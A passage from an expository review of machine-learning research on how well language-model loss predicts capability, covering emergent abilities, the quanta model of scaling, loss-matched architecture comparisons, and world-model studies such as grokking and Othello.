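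The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to reproduce photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs reproduced to within a fixed error, an "emergent" ability appeared.

They concluded that some claimed emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that emergent abilities are impossible. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that what people care about in practice may really be all-or-nothing.

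The metric argument therefore strengthens the case for loss, but only for loss measured on a task's correct answers. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that this loss was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. Anyone with the right test questions can use that improvement as a warning sign that scores may rise later. Average loss on general text is a different quantity, and even with the loss on correct answers, the researchers could not tell at what model size scores would rise sharply.

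### Ability plotted against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of model size, because size alone does not determine loss, as Chinchilla and Gopher show. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, with the same tokeniser, for up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks during training. They used the training loss, which should be close to held-out loss here because 93% of the documents appeared only once.

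On each benchmark, the three models' scores fell on one curve when plotted against loss. At a given loss, model size made almost no difference to the score. When the researchers plotted the same scores against compute, the models mostly followed separate curves. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each for a different length of time, and these showed the same pattern between loss and score.

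Eight of the benchmarks improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), GSM8K (school maths problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to climb. The shared threshold is striking, although the four tests are two kinds of test, each in English and Chinese.

Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU, improved from the beginning, which suggests that the models were not just learning to handle multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues think MMLU scores improved later because the test is harder. It requires knowledge of subjects such as law or physics, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

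They also tried MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The average probability of the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score looked smoother, and their explanation of why is the best part of their reply to the metric argument. The score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Take two models that ignore the question:

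- One always puts all its probability on option A. Over many four-option questions, it averages 1.5.
- The other gives each option 25%. It gets 0.75 every time.

A model that moves from the first habit to the second halves its Brier score without learning anything about the subject. On MMLU, the score was already falling before the threshold, but it fell below 0.75 only after the threshold.

Du and colleagues reinterpret the LaMDA results in the same way. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options, as the published values suggest, only the largest LaMDA model did better than blind guessing on the four tasks they plotted. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a metric is continuous matters less than how its values compare with a baseline for the task.

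This is a good reply to the claim that the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappear under continuous metrics, but it does not address the argument about long answers. GSM8K requires an exactly right result after several steps of working, and Du and colleagues did not try a continuous metric on it, so the flat stretch there could still come from the scoring. Their curves are also less sudden than the word "emergent" suggests, since performance climbs gradually from the threshold.

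"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" proposes a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Model size still matters because it affects the loss. The definition also accounts for cases where a smaller, better-trained model outperforms a larger one.

The threshold of 2.2 is specific to one tokeniser and one mixture of text, so it does not apply to other companies' models. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

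### How a smooth average can hide steps

Suppose that some abilities really do arrive in steps. Why would the loss be so smooth? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, answer that the loss averages over an enormous number of small steps. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. What there is to learn comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a network either has it or lacks it.
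2. Networks learn the quanta in order of usefulness for reducing the loss.
3. How often text calls on the k-th quantum falls as a power law, in proportion to k^−(α+1).

Say that having the right quantum lowers the loss on a token from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a whenever the text calls on a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later ones gives

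loss above the floor ∝ n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta learned, n, is proportional to the size of the network, which gives the size term of the scaling law. The data term follows if a network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

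So the two exponents should be related. Hoffmann and colleagues' size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly close to the 0.28 they fitted. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, which equals the data exponent in that model. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which finishing one skill triggers learning the next. This model predicts equal exponents, which is closer to published results.

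If the quanta model is roughly right, small changes in loss matter more than people usually assume. Chinchilla's estimated loss penalty for its finite size was 0.08 nats. Halving that penalty would lower the total loss by about 2%, but would mean learning nearly eight times as many quanta. Most of the new quanta would be rare, and many would be trivia.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to test the mechanism. Each input had 100 bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the answer was whether the number of 1s at three particular positions was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. On any one subtask, a network's loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order from the most common subtask to the rarest, and the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

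The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). The loss fell abruptly at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call the first kind of token monogenic, meaning it depends on one quantum, and the second polygenic, meaning it depends on many. But gradual improvement on a token is equally consistent with the theory, if the token is polygenic, and with the simpler view that nothing discrete is happening. The researchers say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

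They also looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and grouped those whose predictions seemed to use the same parameters. One group corresponded to a recognisable skill, continuing numbered sequences. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. This is encouraging, but the uncertainty of at least 0.2 makes it a weak test of the theory.

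Later work still uses the idea. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) that separating a language model's loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that the average hides. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to derive a scaling law for developers who are running out of text. Repeating data adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of distinct text.

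### Luck and forgetting

An abrupt drop between two model sizes might also be an accident. Training starts from random parameters, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Michaud and colleagues had only one run of each Pythia size, and they say they would need several runs with different seeds to tell a real step from noise. In their artificial task, they kept the seed fixed when they changed the amount of data, and results varied less across amounts of data than across network sizes. They suspect that the starting parameters influence which quanta a network learns.

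Both possibilities can be true at once. Imagine that at some size, three runs in ten learn a skill completely and seven fail. Averaged over many runs, the skill would grow smoothly with size, but each run would either have it or lack it. Developers train their largest models once, so they would see the step but not the average. Gaining or missing one skill would barely change the overall loss.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* suggests why some rare skills survive and others don't. It proves that in a simplified network, each learnable feature has a utility, equal to the frequency of its task times how much the feature contributes to that task. Such a network with room for N features ends up with the N with the highest utility. Which features it learns therefore depends on more than frequency, unlike in the simplest version of the quanta model. In the experiments, training the small networks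 ten times longer did not help.

Another experiment showed the forgetting directly. The researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, then trained the network on it in a concentrated burst, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned some of the task in each burst and lost it before the next, while large ones kept most of what they had learned and built on it. This happens because a large network soon learns the common tasks well, after which those tasks produce only weak updates and stop overwriting everything else. A skill could therefore appear at the size where networks begin to retain it between encounters.

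### Combining skills

Most tasks people care about require several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use only the scaling law and some assumptions about text to try to derive how models get better at combining skills.

Arora and Goyal begin with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." As with Branwen's sentence about Janelle, a model that cannot resolve the pronoun incurs one bit of loss when asked who "they" are. This whole bit is excess loss, because a human reader knows the answer. They assume that, in general, a model's errors on simple multiple-choice questions about a text closely track its excess loss on the text itself.

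They then assume that each piece of text requires k skills drawn at random from a large set. This random mixing limits how far a model's errors can concentrate on particular skills, because each text that needs one skill also needs k − 1 others. If k = 8 and the model misunderstands 10% of texts, their formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most about 31%. If the model misunderstands only 5% of texts, that limit drops to about 17%.

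The step to combinations is neat:

1. Join the texts together in pairs, and count a pair as misunderstood if either half is.
2. The share of misunderstood items at most doubles. If the excess loss has meanwhile halved, the share is back where it started.
3. Each joined text now calls on 16 random skills, which one can also regard as 8 random pairs of skills.
4. The original guarantee for single skills therefore applies to pairs of skills.

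Under the scaling law, ten times the parameters and data roughly halves the excess loss. Each such step doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence, from one to two, then four, then eight. With 10,000 skills there are over 400 trillion groups of four, so a model competent at a decent share of them must handle combinations it never saw in training. This is a limited kind of generalisation, since the test texts come from the same source as the training text.

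These are guaranteed minimums, and they improve gradually. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". The theory depends heavily on skills being mixed at random, but a difficult proof may need a combination that random text would almost never contain. The theory also does not predict which skills are learned first. Real text has clusters, such as news, mathematics and program code, and Arora and Goyal say they cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within each. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes both this theory and the quanta model for not identifying the basic skills from which the complex ones are built.

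### What should count as emergence?

Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues took the term from Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", about quantitative changes that produce qualitative ones. The survey *Emergence* (2025), which covers fields from physics to sociology, credits their paper with making the comparison with phase transitions, such as water freezing, "concrete and rigorous". Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but improves smoothly under a finer one.

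Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that "emergence" should mean more than a jump in a score. In the study of complex systems, it usually involves a new and simpler level of description, as when a gas is described by its temperature and pressure rather than by its molecules. By that standard, emergence in a language model would mean that the network had come to work in a new way, for example by replacing many memorised sums with one compact procedure. An arithmetic test score is the wrong kind of evidence for this, since a gradual improvement could be emergent and a sudden one might not be.

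Some evidence of abrupt change does not rely on pass-or-fail scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measurements, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Its author presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim, but Schaeffer and colleagues never denied that such hard limits exist.

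For anyone using loss to judge capability, the dispute over the word matters less than whether a new ability can be seen coming.

### Predicting the next ability

Snell and colleagues found a way to see some of them coming. They fine-tuned models that were still at chance on a test, using examples of that test, and noticed that fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning data, the earlier the improvement starts. They describe the scores with a line that is flat and then bends:

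score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which improvement begins, B is the score before that point and A is the slope after it. By fine-tuning on different amounts of data, they measured how E moves, and fitted

E = k × (log of the number of examples)^α + C

They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which an ordinary model will start to do better than chance.

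Snell and colleagues tried this on MMLU, GSM8K, a set of common-sense questions and a grammar test, using checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models. The forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the actual values, and often closer. In some cases the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. They also confirmed Du's result that models of different sizes behave alike at the same loss, and found that it holds after fine-tuning.

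However, an error of 0.1 nats can be large, since it is twice the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A factor of four in compute is also a short range for a company planning its next few models. Most importantly, the method needs a test for the ability and several hundred examples to fine-tune on, so it can only forecast abilities that somebody has already thought of. It may still be useful for a dangerous ability such as writing malicious software, because people know roughly what to test for.

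Michaud and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text and work out from that when a model will learn it. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a skill like proving theorems, which probably depends on many quanta with very different frequencies.

The average loss doesn't show which abilities a model has gained, since learning to add and learning a batch of birthplaces could lower it equally. A developer whose model's loss keeps falling has good reason to expect new abilities, and can match past abilities to past loss levels, as OpenAI has done with its own models. But to find out which ability comes next, the developer has to break the loss down by task or test the model.

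## Experiments with models matched on loss

If loss fully determined capability, two models with the same loss on the same text would be equally capable. Researchers can test this by building pairs of models that differ in one aspect of the training or the network but have almost the same loss. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing finished models, which differ in budget, data and post-training at once.

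### Models at the floor

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) therefore generated text from three sources whose probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each), and Meta's OPT language models. They trained networks to fill in a missing token until the loss almost reached its lowest possible value, the entropy of the text, which was 3.196 for the grammar. A model that reaches this minimum gives the true probabilities, so two such models agree in every context, not just on average.

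The researchers then varied three things:

- how long training continued after the loss had stopped falling;
- the size of the network, from 2 million to 730 million parameters for the transformers;
- the training method, by adding an "adversarial" objective meant to spoil the network for later tasks without raising its loss.

To see how well each network transferred, they trained a simple linear classifier on its internal activations. The classifier had to recover something hidden, such as the grammatical symbol that had produced part of a sentence. Larger networks beat smaller ones with the same loss by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Training past the point of convergence also helped, by 1.6 points on a grammar task and 4.0 on a Markov task. The table shows the effect of the training method on a network with 235 million parameters:

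| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A, % | Accuracy on task B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table is an imaginary model whose internal activations are the correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss, but it does worse on task B than every normally trained transformer in the comparison. Ordinary networks evidently compute useful intermediate information while making their predictions, and a simple classifier can't recover that information from the predictions alone.

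Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Many parameter settings reach the lowest possible loss, but some are flatter than others. Because text is partly unpredictable, each batch still changes the parameters after the network reaches that loss. The changes are largest in the directions where the loss rises most steeply, and the researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, these changes gradually move the network towards flatter solutions. More training therefore gives a flatter solution. A larger network can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat. As the grammar models grew, their measured steepness fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and their accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

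The paper uses a toy language of matching brackets to explain why a flat solution should transfer better. One network finds a missing bracket by counting the brackets of each kind, and another gets the same answers by combining many random features that partly cancel. The counting solution is flatter, and it also works on strings that break the rules of the language.

This is strong evidence that equally good predictors can differ internally, but weaker evidence that they differ in everyday capability, because two models that give the same probabilities in every context will also write the same text. Their differences appear only when someone adds a classifier, trains them further, or gives them text unlike their training data. No large model has come close enough to the lowest possible loss on real text for anyone to repeat the experiment with it.

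The nearest equivalent with real text comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*. Pretraining data has many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and each would favour slightly different parameters. A network can minimise the average loss at a point far from all of these individual optima, or at a point close to them. In a simplified case with K sources, the researchers prove that

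expected loss on a new task = training loss + (a/K) × σ²

where σ² is the spread of the individual optima and a measures how sharply the loss curves. The new task has to resemble the sources in the sense of coming from the same distribution of tasks. With equal training loss, the network with the smaller spread should then do better on it.

The Nexus optimiser takes a small step for one data source, then another for a second source from where the first step ended, and so on. It uses the total movement as its update, which favours regions where the sources' gradients point in similar directions. On a model with 3 billion parameters, Nexus left the pretraining loss nearly unchanged but improved accuracy by 15% on GSM8K, 8% on the harder mathematics set MATH500 and 4% on HumanEval.

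### More memory without more reasoning

In a mixture-of-experts network, one part of each layer has many versions, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them to process each token. Developers can therefore multiply the parameters with little extra computation per token, and many leading models use this design. Adding experts lowers the loss, but it appears to help some abilities more than others.

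In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained mixture-of-experts networks on two artificial tasks. The first was to memorise a phone book of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. How large a phone book a network could learn depended on its total number of parameters, and a mixture-of-experts network using only 42 million parameters per token beat an ordinary network with ten times as many. The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar graph of 50 points. Extra experts helped little on this task, and performance depended mainly on the number of parameters active for each token.

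The researchers give a mathematical reason, using a one-layer transformer that must decide whether any point connects directly to both the start and the finish. The layer has to fit the information about the connections into a single list of numbers, whose length is the network's width. The experts process this list afterwards, so adding more experts can't recover anything that did not fit. Memorisation doesn't have this limit, because the router can send different items to different experts for storage.

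Jelassi and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts and dense models on real text and mathematics, and compared them at equal perplexity on held-out data. The mixture-of-experts models knew more facts, but the two kinds were about equally good at common-sense and mathematical reasoning.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a larger discrepancy. They trained models on 125 billion tokens, with between 8 and 256 experts per layer and between 2 and 16 of them active. With the number of active experts fixed, adding experts steadily reduced both training and held-out loss. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose as expected, but scores on GSM8K maths problems rose and then fell, although the loss was still improving. At the same training loss, models with more active experts did better at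 mathematics.

The models' loss on the correct GSM8K answers also got worse, so all-or-nothing marking does not explain the drop. Nakamura and colleagues had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer, and separately trained the models on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised scores, but the models with too many experts still scored lower. Programming tests showed a similar pattern.

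They suggest two causes. Reasoning benefits from more computation per token, which extra inactive experts don't provide. And when a fixed amount of text is divided among more experts, each trains on less of it. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all experts, whereas factual recall kept improving with more parameters. They acknowledge that developers with much more text could probably use more experts before reasoning suffered. It is less clear why Jelassi and colleagues found no reasoning deficit at equal loss, though most of their models had at most 64 experts per layer.

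### Deeper networks at the same loss

Other designs err in the opposite direction, reasoning better than their loss would suggest. Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, began with a shallow network and repeatedly deepened it during training by inserting a copy of its middle layers. This "stacking" saved about a fifth of the training time and ended at almost the same held-out loss as ordinary training:

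| Model | Loss | Facts from memory | Questions about a given passage | Maths, with calculator | Maths, without | Average of 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
| 2 billion, stacked | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 22.5 | 32.9 |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| 8 billion, stacked | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 | 32.9 | 36.4 |

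The calculator did the arithmetic, so the test measured whether a model had set up the right calculation, and the average uses the scores with the calculator. Stacking barely changed factual recall, but it raised maths scores by 8 to 11 points with the calculator and 6 to 7 without it. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on GSM8K, where the smaller stacked model solved 10.4% of the problems and its ordinary counterpart solved 5.3%.

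Copied layers stay similar to one another through the rest of training, so a stacked network resembles a looped one, which runs the same layers several times. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) studied looping directly. A single layer run once could not learn to add 32 three-digit numbers at all, but a single layer run twelve times got 99.6% of the sums right, almost as many as a network with twelve separate layers.

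Adding a column of numbers takes many steps, but they repeat one operation and need only one set of instructions. Storing facts is different, because each fact takes up some parameters. Ordinary text contains many facts and phrases to remember, so average loss depends heavily on the number of parameters. A looped network, which runs the same layers more than once, therefore does poorly on that measure. In a comparison of language models, one with 12 layers run twice had a perplexity of 7.90, while one with 24 separate layers, and twice the parameters, had 7.40. The looped model scored lower on factual recall (9.3 against 11.2) but higher on maths problems (34.3 against 29.3).

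The researchers then kept all 24 layers separate but added a penalty that pushed successive blocks of layers to be alike. The perplexity was 7.38, slightly better than without the penalty, and the maths score rose to 36.4. But these scores are somewhat erratic. A weaker penalty left the perplexity at 7.41 but lowered the average on four simple reasoning exercises from 47.5 to 42.5, whereas the stronger one raised it to 57.2. The researchers say it is still an open question why looping favours reasoning in real language models.

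*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares Keel, a new design for very deep networks, with the standard design. At one setting, the standard network had a slightly lower training loss, but Keel did better on the tests.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba and showed that network design doesn't always matter. It can matter, however, when one design allows more steps of computation for each stored fact.

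### Lower loss, worse after fine-tuning

A model that has trained for longer usually has a lower loss and better scores. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, confirmed this for OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, using copies saved during its training. They then fine-tuned the copies to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by about 2% on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

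The cause seems to be that longer training makes a network more fragile. Springer and colleagues trained small models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size also raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. Past some point, this damage outweighs the base model's improvement from further training. In a simplified network they could analyse exactly, each pattern learned in pretraining is one more that fine-tuning can distort. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

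The effect may matter little in practice. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the Chinchilla ratio, and the researchers did not find the problem in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, so it might not have reached the point where the problem appears. The small Llama 3 model, at about 1,875 tokens per parameter, is closer to that point.

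This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that extra training made models transfer better. Springer and colleagues respond that Liu's models had already converged, while models trained on web text rarely converge.

The mismatch between loss and fine-tuning results in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* may shrink as models grow. For a model with 500 million parameters, a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest loss, but 1.0 gave the best performance on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 1.0 was best for both. The experiments covered only a few values at that size, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

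### The few tokens that matter

Average loss counts every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others for a given ability. Long documents are the clearest case. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity predicts performance well on tasks with short texts but much less well on tasks with long ones.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked for the reason using a test in which a model must find a number in a long text. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, so a model can predict it without reading the text. Only predicting the number requires the distant passage that contains it. Perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to accuracy.

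Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so the researchers devised a way to find them:

1. A strong model predicts each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it.
2. The method keeps the tokens that became much more likely with the whole text.
3. It drops any that the strong model still found hard to predict, since distant context did not help enough.

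In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of the tokens depended strongly on distant text. Perplexity over all tokens showed almost no correlation with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. Perplexity on only the tokens that depended strongly on distant text had a correlation of −0.96 with those scores.

The important tokens can be even rarer. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used similar rules and found that they made up 1.42% of the tokens it evaluated. If a model got better at using distant text and gave each of these tokens about seven times its previous probability, its loss on each would fall by 2 nats, but its average loss would fall by only 0.028 nats. A model that never learned to use distant text could match that average by predicting all the other tokens very slightly better.

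A model's perplexity can also improve greatly while the model still fails at a task most of the time. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama-2-7B on arithmetic in texts twice as long as those it had trained on. A technique for extending the model's context window cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but the model still rarely got the exact answer.

### Are these differences second-order?

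A defender of loss as a measure of capability can accept all of this and still argue that the differences are small compared with those between generations of models. Some experiments support this argument. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained using different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and their benchmark results all fell on one curve when plotted against held-out loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models with a lower loss than the baseline also had a higher average score, though ranking them by loss gave a slightly different order from ranking them by score.

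A very small gap in loss may not indicate which model is more capable. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports a loss gap of 0.017 between two 130-million-parameter models with average scores of 41.7% and 42.0%.

The stacking results give a rough estimate of how much the scores of models with the same loss can differ. Going from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters with ordinary training lowered the loss by 0.085 and raised the average score by 4.8 points. Stacking the smaller model raised its average score about as much, by 4.9 points, with no improvement in loss. The benefit varied widely between tasks. Stacking gave about 60% of the larger model's gain on maths problems without a calculator, but less than a tenth of its gain on factual recall.

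That is a large difference for two models with the same loss, and it matters when comparing rival models of similar standing. It is modest compared with a change of generation, since GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The reply therefore holds for large differences in loss. It is less secure if developers combine several such improvements over the years, and nobody has shown how far the gains add up. Almost all of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and researchers have more reason to publish a surprising difference between matched models than a finding that they perform alike.

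The defender can also say that the researchers measured loss on the wrong text. This explanation fits the long-document results well, because choosing the right tokens restored the correlation. It also fits the mixture-of-experts results, because the models' loss on worked maths answers showed the decline that their average loss did not show. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a new language model. In the second stage of training, lower training loss went with worse test scores, which the report attributes to a mismatch between the training mixture and the tests.

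But a text that works better for one purpose can work worse for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied Fang's method to short written-out solutions, where its correlation with the results was only about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. Even on a suitable text, a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in capability. Nexus lowered the loss on text from outside the training mixture by only 0.012 but improved performance on GSM8K by 15%.

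Measuring loss on different text cannot reveal the weakness that Springer and colleagues found in the longer-trained OLMo model. It was the better base model on every task they tried, and the weakness appeared only after fine-tuning had changed its parameters. To detect it, a developer would have to give each base model the same brief fine-tuning and then measure it again.

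## Tests of whether a good predictor has found the rule behind the data

If text is a projection of the world, as Sutskever put it, then a network that predicts text well enough should have reconstructed the process that produced it. Nobody can write down the process behind the web, so researchers test this idea in small worlds whose rules they know, where they can compare what a network has learned with the rules.

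### Addition on a clock

Modular arithmetic works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts over after 113. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, wrote tables of such operations as equations and trained a small transformer on some of the equations. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes between 11 and 13.

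In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but hardly any of the held-out ones until about 100,000 steps. By a million steps, it got nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking". The held-out loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps before falling.

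Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network does after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on the 113-hour clock, and found that it adds by trigonometry:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and stores the angle's sine and cosine.
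2. It combines the two numbers using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the sine and cosine of the sum's angle.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between the sum's angle and c's angle. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. A wrong answer that scores close to the right one for one k generally scores much lower for the others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total.

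To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. The loss rose substantially when they deleted any of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five.

They could then follow the method as it developed. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit while the held-out loss stayed flat. The loss fell sharply only after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Held-out loss therefore did not show that a general method was forming, but it did show whether the network had one that worked. It also exposed failures, as when Power and colleagues found that a network trained on the operation x³ + xy² + y only memorised its training equations, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

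The long delay is probably not typical of language models, which train on most of their text only once. Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and held-out loss disappeared when the network had enough training data.

Even on a task this small, more than one method works. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different methods for the same sums. Two methods that get all the training and held-out equations right can't differ in their answers, because those equations together include every possible sum.

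### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, so working out which moves are legal requires tracking the discs' colours. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on such records to continue games with legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

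They then trained a probe, a small separate network that receives the first network's activations and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe recovered the board accurately, but a simpler linear probe did badly.

A probe can pick up information that a network stores but never uses, so the researchers also adjusted the activations for a given position until the probe's output showed a slightly different board. *Large language models learn to represent the world* explains that the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, although the researchers claim such control only "in certain situations".

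Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network uses a simpler code, which records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The code for a black disc therefore changes with every move. Once they allowed for this, they could read the board linearly and control the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

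### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links between them. Each training sequence listed a taxi ride's origin and destination, then its turns, such as "north" or "south-west". They built three training sets from real pickup and drop-off points. One used the shortest routes, another the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths (as if traffic varied), and the third random wandering.

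All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top-ranked next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. On new pairs of origin and destination, the shortest-path network produced the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then tested for consistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. They also introduced detours, by replacing some of the network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones:

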